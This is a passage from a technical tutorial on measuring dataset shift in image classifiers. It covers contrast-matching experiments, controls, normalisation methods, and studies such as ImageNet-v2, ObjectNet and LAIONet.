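The basic experiment leaves the classifier alone and changes only the test images:

1. For each source test image, pick a random target image of the same class.
2. Give the source image the brightness and contrast of that target image.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the altered source images.
4. Repeat the procedure with source and target exchanged.

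Using individual images, rather than one average for the whole dataset, also transfers the spread of the statistics.

In the hazy-bird example, accuracy was 90% on the source and 75% on the target. Suppose source accuracy falls to 84% when the source images get the target's contrast, and target accuracy rises to 79% when the target images get the source's contrast. The unfamiliar contrast then accounts for 4 to 6 points of the 15-point gap, and correcting it in the target images leaves a residual gap of 11 points.

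Lowering the contrast of the source images and normalising the hazy ones rarely give the same result. Lowering contrast in software keeps nearly all the detail, whereas real haze can hide a distant bird's markings in the camera's noise, so the altered source images are easier to classify than truly hazy ones. Normalising the hazy images restores their contrast but amplifies the noise. If even a classifier trained on hazy photographs would get only 80% of them right, as supposed in an earlier section, contrast correction is unlikely to do much better.

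To match resolution and compression, you can shrink the source images or save them at a lower JPEG quality, but you can't recover detail that the target images have lost. A super-resolution model would fill in plausible detail, which might help the classifier or mislead it.

### Controls

Accuracy may fall because the classifier is sensitive to any alteration, not to low contrast in particular. A sham transform tests this by changing the pixels just as much, but in a way unrelated to the difference between the datasets. Halving the contrast of an image with σ = 0.20 produces a root-mean-square pixel change of 0.10. Raising every red value by 0.12 and lowering every blue value by 0.12 produces about the same change, but leaves the average of the three channels unchanged. If this tint lowers accuracy by 1 point and halving the contrast lowers it by 6, sensitivity to any alteration isn't the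 main explanation. A bird classifier could be sensitive to color in particular, so it's worth trying more than one sham transform.

Another sham control gives each source image the statistics of a different source image from the same class. The images go through the same software, rounding and clipping, but the dataset's overall statistics stay almost unchanged, so any drop in accuracy comes from the procedure itself.

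People should also label the altered images. If they label 97% of the original photographs correctly but only 90% of the altered ones, the alteration has destroyed information, and some of the classifier's drop in accuracy is unavoidable. Each person should see only one version of a photograph, because someone who has seen the original will remember the answer.

### Other corrections and what they can damage

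Most classifiers subtract the same mean from each colour channel and divide by the same standard deviation for every image, so this step doesn't remove differences between images. *Per-image normalisation* uses each image's own mean and contrast instead. It removes all differences in those two statistics, including useful ones. For example, it makes night and day photographs equally bright, although the time of day may help to identify an owl. It also fills almost empty images with amplified noise.

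*Histogram matching* adjusts an image so that its whole distribution of brightness matches that of a reference image. It sorts the pixels of both images from dark to light and gives each pixel the value of the pixel with the same rank in the reference. The result depends heavily on what the images contain. If you match a photograph that is two-thirds bright sky to one that is one-third sky, half of the sky comes out dark.

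Pathologists use their own versions of these methods because laboratories stain tissue in different shades. According to *Domain Adaptive Cascade R-CNN for MItosis DOmain Generalization (MIDOG) Challenge* (2021), Reinhard normalisation matches the mean and variance of the colours, while Vahadane normalisation matches a table of stain colours. The paper warns that converting every slide to one style may not help a model with stains absent from its training data. The paper therefore uses normalisation as augmentation, choosing the method and target colours at random during training.

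A *Fourier amplitude swap* also changes sharpness and texture. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The swap keeps one image's phases and takes the amplitudes from another. Phases carry most of the layout, so a bird in the first image usually remains recognisable. A full swap also transfers brightness and contrast, because the amplitude of the constant wave gives the mean brightness and the squares of the other amplitudes add up to the squared contrast, up to a scaling factor. But image content such as ripples and feathers also affects the amplitudes, so the swap can leave a faint pattern from the other image. Swapping only the lowest frequencies reduces this problem but no longer corrects for blur or noise.

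It's also possible to adjust the network and leave the images alone. Many image networks contain *batch-normalisation* layers, which rescale each internal feature. For a feature with value h, the layer computes

γ × (h − m)/s + β

where m and s are the feature's mean and standard deviation on the training images, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. Suppose a feature that responds to the edges of feathers has m = 2 and s = 1. A sharp edge with h = 3 gives (3 − 2)/1 = 1. If haze halves the feature's values, the same edge has h = 1.5 and gives −0.5, as if it were weaker than average. Re-estimating m and s on hazy images gives 1 and 0.5, and the edge gives 1 again.

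Re-estimating the averages needs no target labels, but the estimates depend on the class mix. If the target contains many more water birds than the training data, the layer will subtract part of the signal that distinguishes them. If accuracy recovers, that doesn't show contrast caused the drop, because the method compensates for anything that shifts the features, including a new kind of background. Networks that use layer normalisation, as most vision transformers do, have no stored averages to re-estimate.

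The remaining option is to retrain on images with randomly altered contrast or colour. This *augmentation* can be done without knowing the target's exact statistics, and it can make the classifier less sensitive to the altered property. But it also changes the classifier in other ways. It may raise accuracy on both datasets by making training images harder to memorise. If the random changes are too strong, the classifier may learn to ignore useful colours, such as the red of a robin's breast.

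### Matching within each class

Suppose photographs of land birds have an average brightness of 0.6 and those of water birds 0.4, in both datasets. The source has 80% land birds and the target 20%, so the pooled averages are 0.56 and 0.44. Someone who compares only the pooled averages will conclude that the target is too dark, although the difference comes entirely from the mix of birds.

Adding 0.12 to every target image removes the difference in average brightness, but it also raises the average for water birds to 0.52, much closer to that of land birds. A classifier that uses brightness will then mistake more water birds for land birds. Comparing the datasets within each class would have shown that there was nothing to correct. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise point out that harmonisation, which makes medical images from different scanners look alike, can correct an acquisition shift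 but fails when the cause of the difference is a change in prevalence.

Matching within each class can also mislead, because the edit then depends on the label. Suppose the source is as before, but both kinds of bird have an average brightness of 0.5 in the target. Matching within classes darkens the target's water birds to 0.4 and brightens its land birds to 0.6. If the classifier relies on brightness, its accuracy will rise, partly because the edit has added information about the label to the images.

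To check for this, you can apply the same shift to every class. Here the within-class differences between source and target are +0.1 for land birds and −0.1 for water birds, so the average shift is zero and accuracy stays the same. If accuracy recovers when each class is matched separately but not when every class gets the same shift, this suggests that the classifier uses brightness as a clue to the label.

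### Contrast as a spurious feature

Low contrast can make an object hard to see, and it can also be a spurious feature if it correlates with the label in the source data. For example, a hospital might X-ray patients with severe pneumonia using a portable machine, because they are too ill to leave their beds, and that machine's images might have lower contrast. A classifier can then score well by treating low contrast as a sign of pneumonia. It will do worse at a second hospital that uses one machine for everybody.

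If the developer normalises all the images and retrains, the classifier can no longer use contrast and the gap may close. The original classifier was relying on contrast as a spurious feature, but the normalised images no longer show this, so the developer may wrongly conclude that the gap was a harmless matter of image quality. Tabulating each statistic by class in the source dataset before removing it can show whether it is correlated with the label.

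The original classifier's recall for each class can help distinguish the two effects. If you lower the contrast of all source test images, poor visibility would normally reduce recall for both classes, though a classifier may also default to one answer when the images show little detail. Reliance on low contrast as a sign of pneumonia should raise recall for pneumonia and lower it for healthy patients. You can also raise the contrast. Clearer images shouldn't make pneumonia harder to recognise, so if recall for pneumonia falls, reliance on low contrast is the more likely explanation.

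### Artificial lines and colours

Some experiments add a pixel difference deliberately, so its relation to the label is known. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) did this with CIFAR-10 and photographs of cats and dogs, training ResNets, a common type of image network.

In one test, every CIFAR-10 image had a line added to its third colour channel. The line was the same for every class, so it contained no information about the label. Making it brighter at test time, as a camera fault might, lowered accuracy by at least 27%.

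Their explanation is that the third channel contains both the line and a copy of the picture. The network uses the picture in all three channels, so it can't use the third without taking in the line. The line hardly varied during training, so the network didn't learn to cancel it out. To make room for the line, they had compressed the picture's values in this channel to a ninth of their normal range. This made the picture very faint, but the network still depended on the channel.

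In control experiments, they removed the picture from the third channel and left only the line, and changing the line's brightness no longer affected accuracy. When half the training images had a horizontal line and half a vertical one, the network became less sensitive to the brightness change. A Gaussian shift did not cause the failure, and they attribute this to its direction not matching the network's weights. The Gaussian shift resembles a sham transform, but it is a fair one only if it alters the pixels about as much as the brightness change does.

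Comparing average colours might have missed the problem. If the line is one pixel wide, it covers 1/32 of a 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, so even the largest change in the tested range would move the third channel's mean by less than 0.02. The channel's contrast would have shown the problem more clearly.

In another CIFAR-10 test, the colour of the lines was correlated with the label. Half of each class's training images had that class's own combination of lines, and the other half had combinations belonging to other classes. Accuracy fell by at least 10% when the correlation no longer held. This is less than the loss from the uninformative line, although the two changes weren't equally strong. The size of a drop therefore doesn't show whether the classifier was using the altered feature to predict the label.

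The test on cats and dogs used 18,000 training photographs, of which about 20 were greenish and the rest bluish, with the colour independent of the animal. A bluish image had 95% of its brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green, and a greenish image had the reverse. When all the test images were greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20%. Adding the two channels gives the same picture for both kinds of image, but subtracting green from blue gives a normal picture for a bluish image and a negative for a greenish one. A network that had learned to use the difference between the channels would therefore fail on greenish images.

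The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish, so more varied colours in training seem to help. Normalising each channel per image should also work here, because the blue and green channels contain the same picture at different strengths and normalisation would equalise those strengths. Rounding would still limit the detail in the weaker channel.

### Compression and camera traces in pretrained models

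Much larger modern models also respond to pixel statistics, including some that people can't see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 pretrained models, which turn images into lists of features. They trained a linear classifier on each model's features to identify how an image had been processed. The most sensitive models were those trained to match images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. With features from some of these, the classifier identified the level of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy, though it had only six levels to choose from for JPEG and three for each of the others.

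Camera traces were weaker but still present. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each photograph so that the models could not use its subject. All the caption-trained models still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. The researchers also checked the ten images most similar to each photograph, with nothing covered. With one version of CLIP, 70% of these came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), versus 53% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. Subject matter may explain part of this, since people photograph different things with their phones.

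To test acquisition shift more directly than most pairs of datasets allow, they photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Any difference in a model's answers between the two photographs must come from the camera or from small changes in the scene between shots.

A trace can be present in the features without changing the predicted class. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on predictions separately by classifying each test image from the labels of its nearest neighbours. In one condition, images of the correct class had the same processing as the test image and all other images had different processing. The other condition reversed this. The images show the same things in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy measures how much processing alone can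 shift the prediction towards or away from the correct class.

They argue that models learn these traces because processing correlates with the label in the training data. In ImageNet, the association between class and JPEG settings is weak. Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 0.047 for the usual 1,000-class version and 0.067 for a larger version. Models trained on the larger version were more sensitive to processing, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two versions also differ in size and number of classes.

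Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings, then recompressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's combination and the rest with a random one. As this share rose, a ResNet trained on the images became more sensitive to compression. When the share was high, its accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images recompressed with their class's settings. An edit that depended on the label thus raised the accuracy of a classifier that had learned to use it.

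Accuracy on the original test images hardly fell when the associations were weak. The weakest artificial association had a Cramér's V of about 0.1, twice the natural value in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The link between JPEG settings and class in ImageNet therefore probably reduces overall accuracy only slightly, although a single average could hide strong links in a few classes.

In LAION, a large web collection of captioned images, camera settings are associated with subject matter. Photographs of football, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues trained CLIP-style models on three subsets of 6.4 million images, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166. The model trained on the subset with the strongest association was the most affected by the type of camera and the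 worst at recognising objects. The subsets also differed in their variety of topics, which may explain some of the difference in recognition.

Correcting one statistic may not be enough to remove this reliance. When only JPEG settings were correlated with the class, the network also became better at detecting resizing and the make of camera, perhaps because it had become sensitive to fine pixel detail in general. But correcting for one trace can also reduce sensitivity to others. Training with random blur made networks less sensitive to processing but had little effect on their sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with random colour changes and greyscale conversion greatly reduced sensitivity to both.

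These two studies altered compression, sharpening and resizing in the test images, but not contrast. The random colour changes used in training usually include changes in contrast, so the result may also hold for contrast, but the matching experiment is still needed on the datasets in question.

### Stain colour in Camelyon17

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) tested a colour augmentation on real images from Camelyon17, the tumour dataset with the 22.9-point gap, where the test hospital's slides are unusually stained. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, they retrained classifiers with *stain colour jitter*. Pathologists usually stain tissue with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin. The jitter estimates the amount of each dye at each pixel, changes the amounts at random, and converts the result back into a colour image. According to *Consistency Regularization for Domain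 Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023), this randomises each image's average stain level and keeps all other information.

Gao and colleagues call stain jitter a *targeted* augmentation because it randomises a feature that varies between hospitals but doesn't help to diagnose tumours at new ones. It doesn't change the shapes of the cells. They compared it with training on unaltered images and with RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image changes. They also tried stain jitter while fine-tuning CLIP.

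Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) later studied the same dataset in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* and used no stain augmentation. They trained a model to learn what images of each class look like. To classify a new image, they added noise to it, had the model remove the noise once for each possible class, and chose the class with the smallest error.

| Study | Training | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Gap |
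|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | no augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% | 24.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | RandAugment | 94.9% | 75.3% | 19.6 |
| Gao and colleagues | stain colour jitter | 96.7% | 90.5% | 6.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | CLIP, no augmentation | 99.5% | 96.0% | 3.5 |
| Gao and colleagues | CLIP, stain colour jitter | 99.4% | 97.1% | 2.3 |
| Li and colleagues | standard classifier | 95.2% | 78.3% | 16.9 |
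| Li and colleagues | generative classifier | 98.3% | 90.8% | 7.5 |

Without CLIP, stain jitter reduced the gap from 24.1 to 6.2 points, or by about three quarters. Target accuracy rose by 25.3 points, more than the original gap, but a gap remained because in-domain accuracy also rose, by 7.4 points. These figures are averages over 20 training runs, and the standard errors of the two target accuracies are 2.6 and 0.9 points, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

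Stain colour may not have caused three quarters of the gap, because the jitter also raised in-domain accuracy, which suggests that it helped the classifier learn better features in general. The generative classifier reaches about the same target accuracy as the jitter, 90.8% against 90.5%, without any special treatment of colour. Perhaps it learned to give stain colour little weight, in which case both methods fixed the same problem, but we can't tell from its accuracy alone. Li and colleagues also describe the results on this dataset as noisy.

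How much of a gap is due to stain colour depends on the classifier as well as on the two datasets. Without special methods, the gap is 24.1 points in one study and 16.9 in the other, but only 3.5 for CLIP. Stain jitter closed about a third of CLIP's gap, only 1.2 points, but it also removed more than a quarter of CLIP's errors on the target.

Even the part of the accuracy gap due to stain colour could arise either because the test hospital's colours are unfamiliar or because the classifier used colour as a clue to the label. Gao and colleagues report that stain colour is associated with the label in the training data. They attribute such associations to the small number of training hospitals. With only three, differences in stain can happen to coincide with real differences between the hospitals' patients, such as the stage of the cancer. More slides from the same hospitals would not remove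 the coincidence. For a simplified linear model, they prove that if there are fewer training hospitals than features that vary between hospitals, the error on new hospitals stays above a certain level, however many images each hospital supplies.

An augmentation can also be tested by how evenly a classifier trained with it performs across hospitals. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) trained a network to redraw Camelyon17 images in the stain styles of different hospitals. The standard deviation of the tumour AUPRC across unseen hospitals was 0.22 with geometric augmentation only, 0.14 with ordinary colour changes, and 0.08 with the redrawn images.

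The matching experiment is still needed alongside these retraining results. To measure how stain colour affects an existing classifier, you could recolour patches from the test hospital in the stains of the training hospitals, and vice versa, without retraining the classifier. A pathologist would need to check that the recoloured tumours are still recognisable. Comparing recall for tumour and normal patches before and after recolouring would help to show whether the new colours make the two classes harder for the classifier to distinguish or bias it towards predicting tumour.

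## Measuring what the collection procedure contributes

Two datasets can have the same class mix and pixel statistics and still contain different kinds of pictures, because people chose the images. They usually start by searching, often on a photo-sharing site, for pictures whose captions or tags mention the class. Software may then filter out some of the results, and annotators keep the remaining pictures that they think show the class. A search for "robin" finds photographs that somebody thought worth uploading, and annotators working quickly may keep a robin on a lawn but reject one half hidden in a hedge.

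To study such choices, which editing the images can't undo, researchers can repeat the whole collection procedure and test the same classifiers on the new dataset. If accuracy falls, either the original score overstated the classifiers' accuracy or some step came out differently the second time. Researchers can then deliberately change one step to see how much it affects accuracy.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

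ImageNet's creators collected candidate images for each class from search engines such as Flickr. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the images that showed the class. They included an image if a convincing majority of the workers who reviewed it picked it.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the same steps to build a second test set, ImageNet-v2. They searched Flickr for images uploaded in about the same period and showed workers grids of 48 candidates, with instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained images from the original test set, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for both old and new images. For each class they then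 drew ten new images whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the original images, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

Although the two test sets seemed to match, models scored about 11 to 14 points lower on the new one. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 test images, chance explains at most about one point of the drop. Years of tuning models on the original test images could also have inflated the old scores, but later models, which had been tuned more, lost slightly less than earlier ones. This rules out the most worrying kind of overfitting, in which the drop grows with more tuning, but not a kind that inflates every model's old score by the same number of points.

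Recht and colleagues concluded that the images themselves probably differed. They built two more test sets from the same candidate pool, changing only the rule for choosing the ten images per class:

| Rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution (ImageNet-v2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
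| The images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. This is about as large as the difference between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (from 2012) and a few others of similar accuracy. How strictly annotators filter the images therefore has a large effect on accuracy. This makes the 11.8-point drop harder to explain, because the original test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below that of ImageNet-v2.

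### Matching on a noisy measurement

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the accuracy drop to the matching of images by selection frequency. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency, so matching on these estimates admits images whose true frequency is lower than estimated.

They compare it to matching coins. Suppose one pile contains trick coins that always land heads and another contains fair coins. You flip each fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. Their results so far match those of the trick coins, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

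The Flickr candidates had not yet been filtered, so they included many images with low or middling selection frequencies, whereas ImageNet's images had already been filtered. A Flickr candidate that eight of ten workers select is therefore more likely to be a middling image that scored high by chance than is an ImageNet image with the same score.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let s be an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would pick it, and let n workers judge each image. Suppose that s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution in the candidate pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. (Beta distributions are a family of curves between 0 and 1.) The matched set then follows a mixture of the two:

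n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × the pool's distribution

With α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 50% in the pool and 60% in ImageNet, and the ImageNet curve is exactly 2s times the pool curve. Perfect matching would therefore keep each candidate with a probability proportional to 2s, and a picture that no worker would ever pick would never get in. But the experimenter sees only k, the number of workers out of ten who picked the image. The average true frequency of candidates with k picks is (k + 2)/14, so matching keeps them in proportion to 2(k + 2)/14. A candidate with true frequency s gets 10s picks on average, which makes its average chance of being kept proportional to

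2(10s + 2)/14 = 10/14 × 2s + 4/14

The first term is the correct rule, and the second keeps every candidate equally often. With ten workers per image, 4/14 of the matched set (29%) therefore still has the same distribution as the candidate pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 4/44 (9%). The average true frequency of the matched set is 57.1% with ten workers and 59.1% with 40, and it approaches 60% as the number of workers grows.

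Recht and colleagues couldn't see this in their own averages because they had calculated the 73% for ImageNet-v2 from the same readings they had used to choose the images. Detecting the chance error in those readings requires new ones, which Engstrom and colleagues collected from 40 workers per image, with images from both test sets in the same grids. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the ImageNet-v2 images 80.7%, each with a margin of error of 0.1 points. ImageNet-v2 was therefore 4.5 points lower than the original, whereas in the first study it had been 2 points higher, at 73% versus 71%.

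Both averages are much higher than before, which Engstrom and colleagues attribute mainly to screening the workers and paying them more. This change in the workforce makes the two studies harder to compare, but the workers didn't know which dataset an image came from, so it should affect both sets about equally. The bias also appears in the original study's data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of each candidate's annotations and checked the result against the rest, the chosen images' true average frequency was 2 to 3 points lower than it had seemed. Using five annotators instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected from the formula.

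The same thing can happen with any noisy score. If researchers match patients from two hospitals on a single doctor's grading of severity, and one hospital's patients are generally less ill, the matched patients from that hospital will still tend to be less ill than their grades suggest. Researchers can check for this by setting some readings aside before matching.

### How much of the gap remains

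To estimate what the lower selection frequencies cost, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted ImageNet-v2 to have the original test set's frequencies. This is the same arithmetic as reweighting classes, with the number of picks in place of the class:

adjusted accuracy = sum over k of (accuracy on ImageNet-v2 images picked by k of 40 workers) × (share of original images picked by k of 40 workers)

The adjustment raised accuracy on ImageNet-v2 by 6.0 points on average, reducing the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. But readings from 40 workers are still noisy, so the adjustment has a weaker form of the bias it is meant to remove. The researchers tried two ways to reduce this remaining bias.

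One method was the *jackknife*, which is standard in statistics. It repeats the calculation with one worker's reading left out each time to see how the result depends on the number of readings, n, and then estimates what the result would be without noise. It assumes that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The method lowered the estimated gap to 4.6 points. The relation wasn't quite that simple in the data, and Engstrom and colleagues think 4.6 is still too high.

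The other was an explicit model of the true frequencies, which described each dataset's frequencies as a mixture of three beta distributions and a classifier's accuracy at each true frequency as a smooth curve. They then found the distributions and curve that best reproduced the data once the noise from 40 workers was added. Of the original gap of 11.7 ± 1.0 points, 3.6 ± 1.5 remain, so differences in selection frequency account for about 8.1 points.

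The model treats workers as interchangeable, although some select more images than others regardless of what they are shown. Engstrom and colleagues expect that allowing for this would explain still more of the gap. They also point out that the ImageNet images satisfied one group of workers when the dataset was made and another group years later, whereas the ImageNet-v2 images had to satisfy only the second group. Nobody can correct for this difference without knowing more about the original experiment. The figure of 3.6 depends on the shapes chosen for the curves, though it changed little when the researchers varied the number of parameters. The fall from 11.7 to 5.7 depends only on the new readings, so the claim that the mismatch explains about half of the gap is better supported than the claim that it explains 70%.

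The correction explains why ImageNet-v2 contains more of the images that models get wrong, but the errors on those images are still real. It can't identify what makes the images difficult, because the 8.1 points include the effect of anything that goes along with a low selection frequency, such as a small object or an odd pose.

Later work has looked for further causes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) accepts the corrected figure and mentions a suggestion that the two test sets differ in how many images have several valid labels. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug, which are all ImageNet classes, but ordinary accuracy counts only one label as correct. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested 315 pretrained networks, which lost roughly 6 to 14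 points on ImageNet-v2. The gap narrowed noticeably when any valid label counted as correct, and the paper concludes that the drop is largely a result of single-label scoring.

"Largely" is probably too strong, because accuracy still fell by 5 to 8 points in another study that accepts every valid label. The two explanations may also overlap, since crowd workers may hesitate over a picture when the labelled object is one of several. If the explanations overlap, the points explained by scoring and by selection frequency can't be added.

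### People on both test sets

That other study is *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). Three authors first spent months deciding which labels were acceptable for about 40,000 images from both test sets. Five authors then classified 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together, choosing among all 1,000 classes. The table shows the share of answers that matched any acceptable label.

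| | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion extra images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

This seems to contradict the explanation based on selection frequency. If ImageNet-v2 contains harder images, people should do worse on it too.

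People may lose a point or two of accuracy on the new images, since with 1,000 images per set, each person's measured gap has a margin of error of about 1.5 to 2.5 points. They also make so few mistakes that even a large relative increase would change their accuracy only slightly. But this can't fully explain why people lose less accuracy than the models, because FixRes and Human D are almost equally accurate on the original images, yet FixRes loses 5.9 points and Human D loses 0.9.

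A better reconciliation is that the two studies measure different kinds of difficulty. Selection frequency comes from crowd workers who were paid about 20 cents to scan a grid of 48 pictures. The five labellers had trained for two months and written a guide to the classes. They could look at 100 example images of each class and spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture. They may therefore recognise objects that crowd workers overlook.

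The labelling times offer some support for the idea that the new images take people more effort without causing more mistakes. The median time was a minute or less for 77% of the ImageNet images and 73% of the ImageNet-v2 images, a difference close to what chance could produce. A stronger test would combine the two studies' data. If the reconciliation is right, trained people's accuracy should stay nearly level as selection frequency falls, while the models' accuracy drops.

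Both results can therefore be true. The matching error explains why ImageNet-v2 has more images that are hard for models, and the human scores show that people can classify nearly all of them correctly. The corrected gap is the better measure of whether ImageNet scores are reproducible, because the uncorrected gap compares one set with another that was less heavily filtered. But the correction makes the gap less useful for testing whether models recognise objects as reliably as careful people do, because it removes the images needed for that comparison.

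The human scores also have weaknesses. The labellers helped judge which answers were acceptable, although they couldn't see which answers were theirs. Three of them had reviewed the same images at least six months earlier, but the two who hadn't show equally small gaps. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that two newer models beat the best human on the original test set over all classes, though people were still slightly ahead on inanimate objects. That comparison uses only the original images, so it provides no evidence about the gap.

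### Photographing objects to order

Researchers can also design a procedure to counteract photographers' habits, rather than repeat an existing one. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to photograph things in their own homes. An app randomly assigned each worker a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), a position for the object and one of three camera angles, so a chair was as likely to be lying on its side in a bathroom as standing in a living room. Workers saw no example pictures, because examples might have influenced their choice of object.

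Of 95,824 photographs, 50,000 passed the checks. Barbu and colleagues told the checkers to be permissive, to avoid favouring images that are easy for people. The photographs cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, six models trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own images of the same classes. Seven people scored about 95% in a preliminary test, so most of the objects are recognisable.

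It would be useful to know how much each of the three instructions contributes. Barbu and colleagues report a difference between the best and worst settings of 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. To get these figures they ranked the settings within each class from best to worst, then averaged the ranked accuracies over the classes. This is another case of selecting on a noisy measurement. There are about 41 photographs per class in each room, and the network they analysed, a ResNet-152, was 29% accurate. At that accuracy, the best of four rooms would beat the worst by about 15 points through chance alone, even if the room made no difference. The same calculation gives about 10 points for the three viewpoints. (Chance differences are smaller in classes that are very easy or very hard.)

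So the effect of background may be much smaller than 15 points. The claim that keeping only the best settings mostly restores accuracy has the same problem. Ranking the settings on half of the photographs and measuring accuracy on the other half would fix it. Because the app assigned rooms at random, one could also compare all kitchen photographs with all bedroom photographs, which needs no ranking. However, the rejection of some photographs may have made the two groups slightly less comparable.

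Training on some of the new photographs is another way to find out what the gap consists of. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of the ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet images per class, accuracy rose from 29% to 50%, closing roughly half of the gap. The rest could be due to the difficulty of the images, or to features in the earlier layers, which retraining the last layer can't change.

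Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, suspected that accuracy was lower partly because ObjectNet's design hadn't controlled the number of objects in each photograph. ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show several, and a prediction that matches an unlabelled object counts as wrong. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes, then tested the models on only the contents of each box, keeping the labels the same. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than in the original study, and 20 to 30 points higher than when he ran the same models on the full photographs. His full-image scores were lower than the published ones, possibly because he didn't use test-time augmentation, which gives a model several altered versions of each image. For bananas, accuracy rose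 from 27% to 70%.

Clutter and framing, which result from how people took the pictures, account for a good part of the ObjectNet gap. But the boxes also give the model help it wouldn't have in use, because a person has already found the object. The fairest comparison would crop the ImageNet photographs too. A large gap remains in any case. Borji calculates that adding 25 points to the best published results wouldn't close it. He also found many photographs that he considers hard for people, which seems inconsistent with the preliminary 95%.

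### Selecting images by their captions

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, changed a different step. They rebuilt ImageNet without annotators, using only the text that accompanies the 400 million images in LAION-400M. They added an image to a class if its text contained one of the class's names and was similar enough to the class's dictionary definition. The second condition keeps the sports brand out of the class "puma". The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

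With every class weighted equally, models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet. Weighting the classes by how often they occur in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, so ignoring the difference in class frequencies between the datasets would have made the effect of the collection procedure look much larger.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the accuracy gap to greater variety within LAIONet's classes, and they attribute ImageNet's uniformity to its annotators. A caption carries much less information than a picture, so selecting images by caption alone can't favour a typical pose or a plain background unless the caption mentions it. Annotators see the whole picture and can reject an unusual one even if it belongs to the class. To measure variety, Shirali and Hardt compared the CLIP features of images in the same class. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's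 images were significantly less alike than ImageNet's, and models tended to do worse in the classes where the difference was larger.

The three versions of ImageNet-v2 allow a direct test of the role of annotators. The version with the lowest selection frequencies was the most varied and the most like LAIONet, and the version with the highest was the most like ImageNet. Another test used surviving captions of ImageNet photographs to find the LAION images with the most similar text. If text alone had determined what entered ImageNet, these images should have been about as uniform as ImageNet's, but in almost 70% of the classes they were significantly more varied.

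In the matching problem, selection frequency was a measure of quality that should be equal in both test sets, but here a high selection frequency is itself a bias. Selecting for it removes unusual pictures of the class, so accuracy on ImageNet overstates how well a model would do on unfiltered pictures.

LAIONet also involves some image-based selection, because LAION's creators had used CLIP to discard images that didn't fit their text. This weakens the evidence that LAIONet's images are no harder. Shirali and Hardt base that claim on CLIP's accuracy, which differs by only 2 points between the two datasets, but that filtering had already removed images CLIP couldn't match to their text. They acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet. Annotators also didn't check each image, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong labels, which would also lower accuracy. Having people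 label a random sample from each dataset would show how much of the 5 to 12 points is due to such errors.

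## Testing directly for reliance on a spurious feature

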